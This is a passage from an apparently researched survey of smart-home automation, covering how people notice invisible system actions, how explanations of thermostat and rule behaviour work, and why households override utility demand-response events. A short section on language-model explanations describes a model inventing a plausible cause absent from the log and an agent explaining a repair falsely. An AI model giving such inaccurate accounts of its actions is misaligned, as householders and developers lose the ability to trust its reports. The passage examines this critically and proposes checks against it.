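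More than half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the person had chosen earlier, and only about 30% came after the thermostat's scheduled "home" and "sleep" settings. Much of what Kane and Sharma timed was therefore people revising their own decisions rather than catching a machine's mistake.

The size of a correction is also an imperfect measure of discomfort. Some people think of a thermostat as a valve and turn it further to heat the room faster. Kane and Sharma saw behaviour consistent with this in about 20% of users. An impatient person who thinks this way would make large, quick corrections without being any colder than anyone else, which could explain some of the difference between 30 minutes and 15.

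The motion sensors add further error. According to earlier research that Kane and Sharma cite, such sensors detect people only about a third of the time they are present. Kane and Sharma therefore filled gaps of up to 30 minutes in the record, assuming the person had stayed in. Filling longer gaps produced longer reaction times.

In the single-occupant homes, 24% of the corrections came within ten minutes of the previous change, probably before many of the rooms had warmed or cooled much. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people knew the schedule or saw or heard the thermostat change. A click or a lit display may therefore have alerted some of them well before the temperature did.

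### Actions that no sense detects

An ambient AI system can make a recording, guess who is at home or message a relative without giving any noticeable sign, unless a designer adds one. Designers usually add indicator lights, notifications, activity logs or written summaries, which reach different people.

An indicator light works for everyone in the room, including guests who have no account, but only if they are looking at it and know what it means. If someone glances at a speaker once every ten minutes on average and its light comes on for ten seconds, the chance that they glance at it in that time is under 2%. A light that stays on all day is easier to spot, but people soon stop treating it as new information. A sound reaches people who are facing the other way, but it also interrupts them, which is already a problem with alarms on hospital wards. A house that chimed for each of 150 actions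 a day would interrupt people as often as one that asked permission for each action.

Notifications reach only people who have the app. An owner who is out can learn that the front door has unlocked, but a visitor gets no notice that the camera has just recorded them. A notification can therefore help the owner correct a mistake while the person affected by the mistake remains unaware of it.

A log helps people trace a strange effect to its cause, but only if they open it. If a system takes 150 actions a day, a week's log has 1,050 entries, which would take 35 minutes to read at two seconds each. Few people will do that unless they already suspect something, so a log is better for questioning an action than for noticing it.

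Written summaries reduce reading time but can introduce errors. Google's home cameras already produce captions and a daily digest. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that a June update added sounds, such as barking or footsteps, to the descriptions of some events. The software also began using clothing and other cues to identify people whose faces are not visible, for customers on the Advanced plan.

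When a system identifies people by their clothing, its summary can hide a mistake. Suppose Anna, a teenager, lends her red coat to a friend, and the system sees the friend arrive at four and records that Anna came home. A parent who knows Anna is at practice will spot the error, but a parent who opened the app to find out where she is cannot, because the summary gives only the system's guess. A caption such as "someone in a red coat, probably Anna", with a link to the video, would at least separate what the camera recorded from what the software inferred.

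McNeal gives no error rates for these features. The false alerts in *SmartBench* are some reason for caution, although describing a video is a different task and the models have since improved. Tests of summary accuracy should cover omissions as well as false statements. Comparing each sentence with its clip will reveal the false statements. Finding omissions requires watching a random sample of the footage, including hours the summary does not mention, which a householder has no reason to do after reading that the afternoon was quiet.

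### Accidental activations of smart speakers

A smart speaker listens continuously for a wake word and treats the speech that follows as a request. If it mistakes television dialogue for the wake word, it may record people who weren't talking to it. They will notice if the speaker answers aloud, but they may not if its only signal is a light that comes on for a few seconds.

Researchers can measure a smart speaker's accidental activations more easily than most invisible actions. They can test the wake-word detector by playing many hours of speech that doesn't contain the wake word, filming the speaker's light, and counting the activations per hour. To find out whether the light makes people notice these activations, they would also need to study real homes, comparing the activations in the device's log with those that residents reported at the time.

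According to McNeal, Google said the June update reduced accidental activations because the assistant had become better at filtering out false triggers. The report gives no rates from before or after the update, so a household can't tell whether ten unwanted recordings a week have become nine or one. The update also made the assistant better at ignoring background speech during Continued Conversation, a mode in which it keeps listening for a follow-up without the wake word. A false trigger in that mode could expose more than one sentence.

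A stricter detector will activate by mistake less often, but it will also miss more real requests. People notice those misses at once because they have to repeat themselves, while they may never learn of a silent activation. A company that tuned its detector based on complaints would therefore tend to make it too sensitive. Counting activations directly would avoid that bias.

### Should systems keep changes below the threshold of notice?

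Designers can also make changes to lighting and heating that people are unlikely to notice. Agogino told nine building managers that most people cannot detect a slow 30% cut in lighting, then asked what they would want from an automatic dimmer. Six chose undetectable dimming, three of them only when electricity was expensive and three whatever the price. Inside Lighting (2025) reports that the IECC, a model energy code, specifies gradual, continuous dimming over no more than 15 minutes when a building responds to a request to cut demand. The code's minimum cut is 20%, about the amount that people failed to notice in the quick-dimming experiments.

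The argument for dimming lights gradually is that abrupt changes distract people and gradual ones mostly do not. A slightly dim office for two hours is also better than a blackout. Newsham and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about emergencies, provided conditions stay reasonably close to recommended practice.

The argument against slow dimming is that people can't correct a change they never notice, and slow dimming hides mistaken changes as well as justified ones. A 30% cut may be large enough to matter even when it happens too slowly to see. Small cuts also add up, since three successive cuts of 20% leave only about 51% of the original light.

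People can also be worse off without knowing why. Someone straining to read at a dim desk may blame a bad night's sleep. Newsham and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people have better mood, comfort and motivation when the light is closer to the level they prefer, so they urge caution about dimming merely to save money. The Canadian recommendations likewise apply only to infrequent emergencies lasting a few hours at most, and the researchers did not intend them to justify dimming every day.

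However, a gradual change need not be secret. Occupants in the Canadian field study knew that afternoon dimming would happen that summer, though not on which days. Explaining the reason for dimming may even make people willing to accept more of it. Elliott and Hu cite work by Akashi and Neches in which 80% of people would accept a 30% cut in light for reading on paper and a 40% cut for computer work. When people had learned about the energy savings, the acceptable cuts rose to 40% and 50%.

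It is less clear whether announcing each episode would make people mind it more. Newsham and colleagues found that people accept deeper dimming when they know its purpose, do not expect it, or have a control, but the studies they reviewed tested these conditions only separately. For a rare emergency, a general warning beforehand, a working control and a record afterwards seem enough. Daily dimming to cut costs is harder to justify without a notice at the time, because the person at the desk loses light so that the manager can save money. A sign by the lift saying that the lights are at 70% until five o'clock would give people a cue to object, and the dimming could still be gradual.

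## Letting people ask why the system acted

Someone who notices that a heater is on still has to find out what turned it on, because each possible cause needs a different correction. The simplest way would be to ask the system.

### Five questions and what the answers need

| Question | What the system needs in order to answer |
|---|---|
| What did you do? | A record of its actions, with times |
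| Why? | The event that set off the action, the sensor readings at that moment, and the rule or estimate that connected them |
| Why not something else? | What the person expected, and the condition or competing rule that prevented it |
| What if? | A way to run the rules or the model on imagined readings |
| How do I stop it? | The controls this person may use, how long each one holds, and anything that would undo it |

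People don't always ask the question they mean. Someone who asks "Why is the heater on?" may mean "Why is it on when the window is open?", and citing the room temperature would answer only the literal question. Answers can also reveal other people's movements. If the heating went off because the last person left at nine, a full answer tells anyone who asks when that person left.

The argument that ambient systems should explain their actions to people goes back to Bellotti and Edwards, two researchers at Xerox PARC. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), they argued that sensors cannot reliably detect the human aspects of a situation, such as someone's mood or whom they trust. The system therefore has to leave many decisions to people, who can make them only if they can tell what it has sensed, how it sensed it and what it is doing as a result.

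Their example is an ordinary thermostat that shows its target temperature. If the room is hot and the target looks reasonable, the person can infer that the air conditioner has a fault. Without the display, the person could not tell a fault from a bad setting. Designers still omit this information. Weber and Renz (2026), in slides on digital heating controls, recommend showing the target temperature and whether the system has switched to its absence mode.

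Bellotti and Edwards also objected to other researchers' proposal to separate applications from sensing and inference components so that developers could reuse those components. Suppose a lighting application receives only the message "room empty". It can report that it turned off the lights because the room was empty, but not that the motion sensor is behind a bookcase. The application can explain why the system concluded that the room was empty only if the component that drew that conclusion also passes on its evidence.

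They also argued that the form of control should depend on how uncertain the system is about what the person wants. If the uncertainty is slight, the system can act, provided the person can easily correct it. If the uncertainty is significant, the system should ask for confirmation, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. They thought Microsoft Word's automatic corrections infuriated people mainly because stopping them was so hard.

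### What people believe after weeks of use

Lim, Dey and Avrahami reported in 2009 that "why" and "why not" explanations made context-aware systems easier to understand. An earlier field study suggests that displaying a system's reasons on a screen may do little to change what people already believe.

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed a colour between red and green to indicate whether the manager was open to interruption. The software based its estimate on signs such as typing and talking, and had learned from the managers' own hourly reports over three months. It could not tell whether the manager was in the room, so an empty office might show green.

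Eight of the managers' staff took part for six weeks. All of them saw the colour, and half also saw up to three of the inputs that had contributed most to the estimate. In five interviews, the researchers asked all eight how they thought the system worked.

As the weeks passed, people named fewer inputs but still got about two right, so a larger share of their beliefs was correct. They mostly revised their beliefs by watching the screens and thinking about what was plausible. One person correctly ruled out cameras as too "Big Brother", while another wrongly ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after a conversation in the office. The group that saw the inputs did no better. Except for sound, nearly every input they learned from the screen was missing from their accounts a week later.

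Beliefs about the overall process hardly changed. One participant thought throughout that the manager set the colour from inside the office, as if by remote control. When the screen showed red while the manager was free, the participant assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key. This participant was in the group that saw the inputs, and took them to be the manager's justification for her choice of colour.

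Each group had only four people, so the study could have detected only a very large difference and does not prove that on-screen reasons are useless. The theory that a person was controlling the colour remotely is more instructive, because every reason on the screen was consistent with it. A sentence saying that software chose the colour would have contradicted it. Someone who holds this theory will also complain to the manager and never report a bad sensor.

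### Explaining a heating system

Researchers in London studied explanations for hybrid heat pumps, which can run on electricity or gas and which few householders know. The pump warms a house slowly, so it may start hours before the scheduled time, and demand response may shift the start again.

In *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems* (2017), Skrebe and Stumpf took 14 people through five imagined situations and sketched an interface with them as they talked. People wanted an explanation when they were uncomfortable or the system did something unexpected. They asked when the room would reach its target temperature and how long a delay would last, but nobody wanted to explore "what if" questions. When the system delayed the heating because of high demand, six people were disappointed that it had not notified them at the time.

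In one situation, people woke at five in the morning in a warm room. The explanation was that the system was preheating for the next period and usually needed two hours. Nine of the 14 said they would lower the target temperature to stop it, although the schedule required the preheating and a lower target would have left the house colder later that morning. In another situation, the system preheated the house to avoid a peak in demand, and everyone accepted this once they appreciated the benefit. Skrebe and Stumpf conclude that an explanation should describe both the action and its benefit to the householder. That seems sensible, but waking up too warm is also more annoying than coming home to a warm house, so the wording may not account for the whole difference in people's reactions.

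The next step was to write explanations and test them. In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior* (2018), Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues identified seven kinds of decision that a householder might question, and asked the system's engineers which data went into each. The explanation for preheating gave the purpose of preheating, the time it would take and the factors behind that estimate, such as how well the house holds heat. One button led to the schedule and another to a graph.

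The researchers then showed 60 people five simulated situations. Fifteen people got no explanation, 15 got text, 15 got a graph and 15 got both. To measure understanding, the researchers asked people to rate their own and scored their written accounts of what the system was doing.

Explanations, especially those in text, improved the written accounts but had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood the system or how much they trusted it. Trust did rise with people's own ratings of their understanding. Asking users whether they understand a system is therefore a poor test of its explanations, because their answers may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

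### Two rules and one heater

Explaining why a device acted is harder when several automations control it. Suppose Marta has two rules for her bedroom heater. The cold rule turns it on if the temperature falls below 18°C after 9 p.m. The window rule turns it off if the window opens. One night the heater is running when she opens the window.

| Time | Event | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Marta opens the window and the window rule runs | Off |
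| 22:12 | The room falls below 18°C and the cold rule runs | On |
| 22:20 | The room is back at 18.5°C and Marta turns the heater off | Off |
| 22:26 | The room falls below 18°C again and the cold rule runs | On |

The window sensor and both rules work, though Marta may well suspect the sensor. The window rule acts only at the moment the window opens, but she thinks it keeps the heater off for as long as the window is open. Giving the window rule priority would not help, because the two rules never run at the same time.

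She could add a condition so that the cold rule runs only while the window is closed. The heater would then stay off at 22:12. But if she closes the window at eleven, when the room is at 16°C, the temperature cannot *fall below* 18°C because it is already there, and the heater may stay off all night. She needs another rule that turns it on if the window closes while the room is cold.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identifies ten classes of bugs like these in if-then rules. They involve the order of events, timing, and wrong expectations about what a rule will do. Marta's window rule has both a timing problem and a wrong expectation.

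An answer to "why not?" can shorten the search. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes software that compares what happened with what the person expected and looks for the smallest change that would have produced the expected result. It generally discards changes the person cannot make, such as different weather. If another rule would immediately restore the unwanted state, the answer has to cover that rule too, which is what Marta needed to know about at 22:20.

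A study of 17 people compared causal answers with answers that say what should have been different. People preferred the causal answers for their simpler language and when time was short, but preferred the other kind when they wanted to solve a problem. An interface could reasonably give the cause first and offer the fix on request. These results show which answers people liked, which may not be the ones that help them most.

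In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had 30 people look for faults in a simulated home with 162 devices. Participants spent nearly three hours each, on average, working on five sets of rules that were almost right. One set kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Participants had to recognise the misbehaviour, find the rule responsible, change it and refine the change. The researchers recorded 16 kinds of obstacle, and people without special tools often failed to fix the rules.

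Two other groups had tools that proposed repairs. In one group, people marked on a timeline the moments when a device had done the wrong thing. In the other, the software inferred those moments from the times people had reversed an automatic action. Both tools then showed how each proposed repair would have changed past events. Both groups were significantly more successful than the people without tools. For Marta, a replay of a night when she closed the window at eleven would reveal the fault in her first repair before she spent a night with it.

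Software can also look for conflicts in advance. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes a tool that flags possible problems in a set of rules and simulates the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 people, it helped them find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. But participants in studies like these know they are looking for a fault. At home, Marta would first have to decide that the running heater was worth investigating.

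### When a language model gives the answer

With a language model, people can ask in their own words and follow up on an answer they don't understand. But the model can produce a convincing answer even when it has no record of the cause.

Suppose Marta asks why her heater came on at 22:12. The event log would show that the cold rule ran when the bedroom fell below 18°C, and that the window had been open since 22:00. A model that answers without using the log might instead generate the explanation that she likes a warm bedroom at night. That may be true, but it isn't why the heater came on, and it would lead her to check her preferences when she needs to edit a rule.

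For fixed rules, the remedy is fairly simple. Software retrieves the relevant log entries, the model puts them into ordinary language, and the answer links to the entries so that Marta can check it. If there is no entry, the answer should state that the cause is unknown.

Explaining a decision is harder when a language model also made it. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. A log of this loop is good evidence of what the agent did and what information it received. The thoughts are probably a better guide to the decision than an explanation written afterward, because the model wrote them before it acted. But they are still generated text and may leave out what caused the decision.

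Developers can check a stated reason by removing it and running the decision again. Suppose an agent's explanation for lowering a blind is glare on a screen. Developers could replay the situation in a virtual home 20 times with the glare and 20 times without. If the agent lowers the blind 18 times with glare and 17 times without, the glare explains very little. This takes too long to answer a householder on the spot, but developers could do it before release for the most important actions.

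Logs also have gaps. Weber and Renz note that heating controls cannot reliably detect a tilted window, so the system keeps heating while warmth escapes. A log from that home would show a cold room and a working heater, but a model could not confirm from the log that a window was open.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested how well six models troubleshoot 25 failures in Home Assistant, a widely used open-source automation system. The failures included automations that had only partly run, sensors that disagreed and cloud services that had gone down. The paper scored each model's commands against a reference answer using F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary commands and reaches 100% for a perfect match.

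Average scores ranged from 33% to 49%. Four of the models had scored between 76% and 90% on ordinary requests involving several devices, so handling failures was much harder for them. Letting the models work in a loop, with or without reflecting on their mistakes, made no clear difference to how well they handled failures, given margins of error of up to ten points. The researchers chose relatively cheap models, and the best ones available in late 2026 would probably do better. Scoring against a single reference answer may also penalise other repairs that would have worked. The scores also cover only what the agents did, and an agent can make a correct repair but explain it falsely.

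### Do people ask, and does the answer help?

One objection to offering explanations is that few people will ask for them. Interest also tends to fade. When Tullio and colleagues put a short survey on their office screens, 29 of the 43 responses came in the first two weeks. People may also learn how a system works by adjusting it, without asking for an explanation.

But an explanation can be worth having even if people use it only once a year. If Marta's rules would misfire on each of 150 winter nights and she asks why in the first week, fixing them then would prevent more than 140 further misfires. The system has to keep a record all the time, however, because nobody knows in advance which action she will ask about. That record also shows what the household does from day to day. Keeping it for a month would cover most questions about a recent change. A shorter period would protect privacy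 better but make faults that develop slowly harder to trace.

The more serious objection is that an explanation may reassure people without helping them judge the system's decision. Stumpf and colleagues say they want to stop users "fiddling" with the heating and to encourage trust and reliance. An electricity distributor and a gas network company funded the project, and both have an interest in customers leaving demand response alone. The aim is reasonable when the system is right, as it was when nine people wanted to turn down the preheating. But the system worked as designed in all five situations in the 60-person experiment, so the experiment did not test whether explanations help people recognise a bad decision.

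A drop in overrides would not show whether explanations help, either. Suppose a heating system makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and people without explanations override 6 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. The table compares two hypothetical explanations that each halve the number of overrides.

| | Wrong decisions overridden (of 10) | Right decisions overridden (of 90) | Total overrides |
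|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Reassuring explanation | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Informative explanation | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Seven errors remain with the reassuring explanation, compared with two with the informative one. A company that counted only overrides would rate the explanations equally, and might choose the reassuring one because it is shorter. To tell them apart, researchers have to include decisions they know to be wrong. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this by exposing 18 people to attacks on their smart heating.

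## Giving households an override that works

Marta can fix her heater once she knows which rule turned it on, because both rules are hers. When an electricity company raises a household's thermostat on a hot afternoon, the householder may also know the cause, but the company made the decision and may set conditions for undoing it.

Utility-controlled thermostats are the best devices for studying overrides at home, because they log overrides. During a demand-response *event*, usually a few hours on a hot afternoon, the utility raises the setpoints of enrolled homes. In Google's version, the utility notifies Google, and Google's servers change the thermostat's setpoint. The householder can change it back at the dial or in an app.

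### Forms of override and what they cost

| Form | How long it lasts | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Change the temperature for now | Usually until the next scheduled temperature | A few seconds each time, and sometimes a reward |
| Hold a temperature until further notice | Until someone cancels it | The benefit of the schedule |
| Switch off the automation | Until someone switches it back on | A search through the settings, and any savings |
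| Leave the programme | Until someone enrols again | The yearly payment |

People use the easiest form of override, a temporary change, far more than the others. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied ecobee thermostats in Ontario. Of 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode the thermostat's programme with a temporary change at least once. Only 76 of the 1,151 households enrolled in a new energy-saving feature switched it off during the study, although another 100 had chosen the "off" setting when they signed up.

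On an ecobee thermostat, a temporary adjustment expires when the next scheduled temperature starts, unless the user has changed that default. Someone who cools the living room at four for a sick child may find it warming up again at five. Holding the temperature until further notice avoids this, but then the air conditioner may cool an empty house all weekend. Neither default suits everyone, but a display that shows "75°F until 5 p.m." would prevent many of the surprises.

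Turning the automation off is more than someone needs if they only find it too strong. The Ontario feature had a slider from 1 to 5, where 5 moved the setpoint most and 1 turned the function off. A household could therefore lower the setting once instead of overriding the automation every afternoon.

The financial cost of overriding depends on the contract. Xcel Energy, a utility that serves Colorado and several other states, pays most new customers $100 for enrolling a thermostat and $25 each October for staying enrolled. If a customer overrode all of 15 events in a summer, at 20 seconds each, it would take five minutes and the customer would still receive the $25. That customer would have little reason to leave, even though the utility would get nothing in return. Under Google's terms for a similar programme, a customer may lose the reward if an event is overridden, so a guest who turns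 the dial may forfeit the host's reward without knowing it.

A simple inequality sets these costs against the discomfort. Let *d* be what the person would pay to avoid an hour of the unwanted temperature, *t* the number of hours it would otherwise last, *e* the effort of overriding (also in money), and *m* any reward lost. Overriding is worthwhile when

d × t > e + m

In an invented example, a person would pay 50 cents an hour to avoid a stuffy room and the event has two hours left, so overriding is worth $1 to them. If the effort (*e*) is equivalent to 10 cents and there is no penalty (*m*), they override. If overriding would also lose them a $2 reward, they leave the setting alone. The designer largely controls *e* and the utility controls *m*, so either can reduce the number of overrides without improving the system's decisions.

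### Why the logs disagree

Sarran and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, analysed 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The average event began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours, and the override rate was 12.9%. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports a rate of 35% for another sample of ecobee users. Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response*, studied 403 thermostats in a Southern California programme. They found that about 15% of participants left an event by overriding it, but that overrides halved the cooling savings.

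Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In the homes Blonz and colleagues studied, 77% of households overrode the thermostat at some point, but overrides occurred on only about 5% of summer days. A utility's reported override rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a share of households, days or events.

Longer events give people more time to become uncomfortable, and Sarran and colleagues found that duration was one of the main predictors of overriding. It probably can't explain the whole gap between 12.9% and 35%, though. If the same fraction *h* of the remaining households overrode in each hour of a three-hour event, then

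1 − (1 − h)³ = 0.129

which makes *h* about 4.5% an hour. At that pace, an event would have to last more than nine hours for the total to reach 35%. The real pace presumably rises as the house warms up, so nine hours is too long an estimate, but the second sample must have differed in other ways too.

Craig and colleagues found that people overrode at similar rates however long the event lasted. This conflicts with the larger study, and the reason is not clear from the summaries of the two studies. The Californian events may have varied less in length, or most people inclined to leave may have left early.

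In every study that examined outdoor heat, it affected how often people overrode the thermostat. In Ontario, people did so on more than 6% of days above 80°F, compared with 2.8% of days at or below 70°F. A programme in a hot region will therefore tend to have more overrides than one in a mild region, even if both raise the setpoint by the same amount.

Sarran and colleagues found that people who often changed their setpoint in ordinary life were also more likely to do so during events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) covers about 5,000 American households and reports that past overrides helped predict later ones. Overrides also varied widely by building type, with semi-detached houses generally having the most.

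The link between past and later overrides has two possible explanations. Some people may live in homes that heat up quickly and have good reason to object every time. Others may have learned from their first override that the control works. A utility would want to know which explanation is right, since insulation might help the first group but would do nothing for the second.

Some of the overrides in these logs would have happened without an event, because people adjust their thermostats anyway. Researchers could estimate how many by counting changes in the same homes on equally hot afternoons when the utility called no event. Subtracting that number would give a better measure of how many people object to the event itself.

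### How a few overrides can halve the savings

It is surprising that 15% of participants could wipe out half the savings. Suppose every home that stays in the event saves an amount *s*, and every home that leaves uses an extra amount *x* compared with not being enrolled at all. If 15% of homes leave at the start and the total saving falls by half, then

0.85s − 0.15x = 0.5s

so *x* is about 2.3 times *s*. Each home that leaves would have to use more than twice as much extra electricity as each remaining home saves.

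This can happen because people usually opt out after the house has warmed up. The air conditioner then has to remove the built-up heat and may run continuously. Homes that don't opt out eventually warm to the higher setpoint and their air conditioners start running again, so their savings shrink. The people who opt out may also have larger houses or worse insulation than those who don't.

The losses from overrides were smallest in the first hour and largest in the last, which fits this account. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav report in *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* that after 160 minutes, overrides pushed electricity use above what it would have been if nobody had enrolled.

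Sarran and colleagues found a smaller effect, with overrides cancelling a share of the expected power reduction that was of the same order of magnitude as the override rate. Craig and colleagues' figure of 50% depends on a model of how much electricity each home's air conditioner would use, as well as on the logs. Still, both studies suggest that utilities cannot ignore overrides when they plan for a hot afternoon.

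Shorter events seem a better first step than making overrides harder, because they would avoid the hours when overrides do the most damage and leave people less uncomfortable. A utility that needs relief for four hours could divide its customers into two groups and run a two-hour event for each in turn. It would get less relief at any one moment but could count on a larger share of it.

The study that reported the 35% figure used a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no tests, to sort users into "compliant" and "non-compliant". It suggests a different approach, in which utilities concentrate on people who are likely to comply. That may spare people who would hate the programme, but it would also send more events to households that look compliant only because nobody there knows how to use the thermostat.

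### The reasons people give at the time

Thermostat logs record when people acted but not why, and people asked months later tend to give neater reasons than they had at the time. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid these problems by sending short questionnaires to the phones of the adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts. A thermostat change triggered some questionnaires, others arrived at random, and participants could also fill one in whenever they liked.

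Each questionnaire was meant to take less than ten seconds. It asked whether the person wanted to be warmer or cooler, what they had changed in the past hour (such as a window, a fan or their clothing), and why. Of 528 responses, 220 included a reason. The researchers sorted these reasons into twelve categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

Immediate thermal discomfort came up in 118 of the 220 answers, or 54%. The next most common reason was outdoor conditions, with 36 answers. Other people came up in 19 answers and routines such as waking up in 18, while only one person mentioned money. In all, 47% of the answers included at least one non-thermal reason.

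A thermostat that treats every override as a sign that someone is too hot or too cold would therefore respond wrongly to many of these actions. If someone turns the heating up because a visitor will complain, the right temperature changes again when the visitor leaves. Someone who wrote "Didn't set it right" was apparently correcting their own mistake.

The 47% figure is a poor estimate of how many people would override a utility for non-thermal reasons, because the 220 answers also include reasons for opening windows and changing clothes, and many followed a random prompt. Pathak and colleagues did find that fan use was more common before a thermostat change than before a random prompt, which suggests that people who change the thermostat are more often uncomfortable than people at random moments.

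The researchers also waited at least 15 minutes after someone arrived home before sending a questionnaire, so that people could get used to the indoor temperature. That suits a study of comfort, but it may miss a common kind of override. In Blonz and colleagues' data, motion sensors detected a jump in activity just before overrides. Some people were evidently coming home to a warm house and turning on the cooling straight away.

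### Two experiments with very different results

Two randomised field experiments appear to disagree about whether people's overrides prevent a smart thermostat from working as intended. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* that they do, while Blonz and colleagues concluded that they mostly don't.

| | Brandon and colleagues | Blonz and colleagues |
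|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1,385 in California | 2,133 in Ontario |
| Period | July 2012 to December 2013 | Summers of 2018 and 2019, with the new feature from August 2019 |
| What the researchers randomised | The offer of a free smart thermostat | A message encouraging ecobee owners to turn on a new feature |
| Comparison group | Kept their existing thermostats | Had the same kind of thermostat but got no message |
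| Electricity price | Rose with total use for over 90% of homes | Depended on the time of day |
| Energy result | No clear saving | 88% less compressor use at peak times |
| Overrides | About 1.7 a day per home | On about 5% of weekdays, at peak times only |

Brandon and colleagues recruited homeowners in places such as shopping malls and festivals. Installers fitted a Honeywell thermostat in 73% of the homes that were offered one. The thermostat allowed people to set a schedule and to change the temperature from a phone, and it compared their settings with those of similar households. The researchers used the homes' electricity and gas meters to measure the effect over 18 months.

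The thermostats reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither effect was statistically significant. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The gas result rules out the predicted saving, but the electricity result doesn't, because its margin of error runs from about 4% less electricity to 4% more.

Brandon and colleagues examined logs from 372 of the homes with the new thermostat to find out what had gone wrong. People scheduled an average of 3.7 setpoints a day and overrode them 1.7 times. Most overrides used more energy, by making the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Brandon and colleagues argue that this behaviour cancelled the savings.

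Their evidence for that explanation is weaker than for the missing savings, because they did not randomise how often people overrode the schedule. Homes that scheduled more setpoints than the median used about 8% less gas than the comparison group. Homes in the top tenth for overrides used roughly 30% more, but those that overrode less than the median showed no significant saving. People who feel the cold may both override more and burn more gas, whatever thermostat they have.

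Some of these overrides were also part of a sensible routine. A few households scheduled about 55°F for the morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and turned it up when they came home at varying times in the afternoon or evening. The log records an override every day, but these households may have been using the thermostat as they wanted.

Everyone in the Ontario experiment had used an ecobee for at least a year. The new feature, part of a software update called Eco+, cooled the house before electricity became expensive and let it warm up between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when the price was highest. Ecobee sent the encouragement on 6 August 2019, and about 80% of the households that received it enrolled in Eco+. To activate the feature, people also had to identify their electricity company and type of tariff. Many did not, and only about 367 households ended up with it running.

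Comparing those 367 directly with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who know their electricity tariff probably differ from people who don't. Blonz and colleagues instead compared everyone who received the message with everyone who did not, then scaled up the difference to account for the households that never activated the feature. This estimates the feature's effect on the households that turned it on because of the message.

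Their setpoints rose by an average of 1.68°F at peak times. The compressor, the part of an air conditioner that uses most of its electricity, ran for 7.3 fewer minutes an hour. That is an 88% cut from the comparison group's already low level of about eight minutes an hour. The households saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day.

Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the actual room temperature and the household's usual setpoint, counting only hours when a sensor detected movement. The gap grew by 0.20–0.25°F on average at peak times. Nearly all of the increase occurred in the third of households usually at home during the day, where the gap grew by an average of about half a degree from early morning to evening. Actual discomfort may have been greater, since motion sensors often miss people who are sitting still.

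### Testing the explanations for the clash

The Californians, who had written their own schedules, overrode them more than the Ontario households overrode an algorithm's changes. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation for the difference, that people object more to somebody else's schedule than to their own.

The Californians may have chosen less comfortable temperatures for themselves than the algorithm set for the Ontario households. Their scheduled temperatures averaged 79°F for cooling and 64°F for heating, although these averages include hours when the house was empty. The Ontario households had cooling setpoints of around 74–75°F, and the new feature raised them by less than two degrees at peak times. Most of the Californians wrote their schedules on the day of installation and may have chosen temperatures they thought they ought to tolerate, whereas the Ontario households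 had had a year or more to learn what they could tolerate.

The size of the change therefore seems to be a good part of the answer, and Blonz and colleagues' data on timing support this. Indoor discomfort stayed fairly low for hours, then rose steeply in the minutes before an override. On many Ontario afternoons, discomfort probably never rose that far, because the house took about three hours to become uncomfortably warm and the peak period lasted only six hours.

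Prices are a less convincing explanation for what people did from hour to hour. Nearly everyone in Ontario paid more for electricity in the afternoon, so waiting until evening to cool the house saved money. But overriding for an afternoon would have cost the households less than 30 cents, and people hardly mentioned money in the answers that Pathak and colleagues collected. The price may have persuaded people to turn the feature on without much influencing whether they overrode it.

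The Californian results do offer weak evidence that the occasion matters. On 18 days when the electricity company issued an alert asking customers to save power, the homes with smart thermostats used 4.0% less electricity than the comparison group. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no such effect, so the saving could be due to chance, or the company's alerts may have been harder to miss.

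The slider that set the strength of the automation probably helped some people in Ontario, because it gave unhappy households an alternative to repeated overrides. The default setting was 4, and 72% of households never changed the value they chose at the start. Of the 318 that did, 55% made the automation weaker and 45% made it stronger. Too few households changed the setting for the slider to explain a large difference between the experiments.

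Blonz and colleagues point out that the Californian thermostats were an earlier generation. This may matter for the algorithm, since the newer ecobee could precool a house and adjust the temperature according to the price. It does not obviously matter for the override, because both thermostats had a phone app. Brandon and colleagues suspect that the older thermostat's app made overriding more common by letting people do it without walking to the thermostat.

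Much of the contrast comes from how the two studies counted overrides. Brandon and colleagues counted every override at any hour, mainly in autumn and winter. Blonz and colleagues counted weekdays with an override during six hours of a summer day, when many people are at work, and left out days when a household already had a hold in place at 10 a.m. Their count would therefore miss a household that had given up on its schedule and set an indefinite hold.

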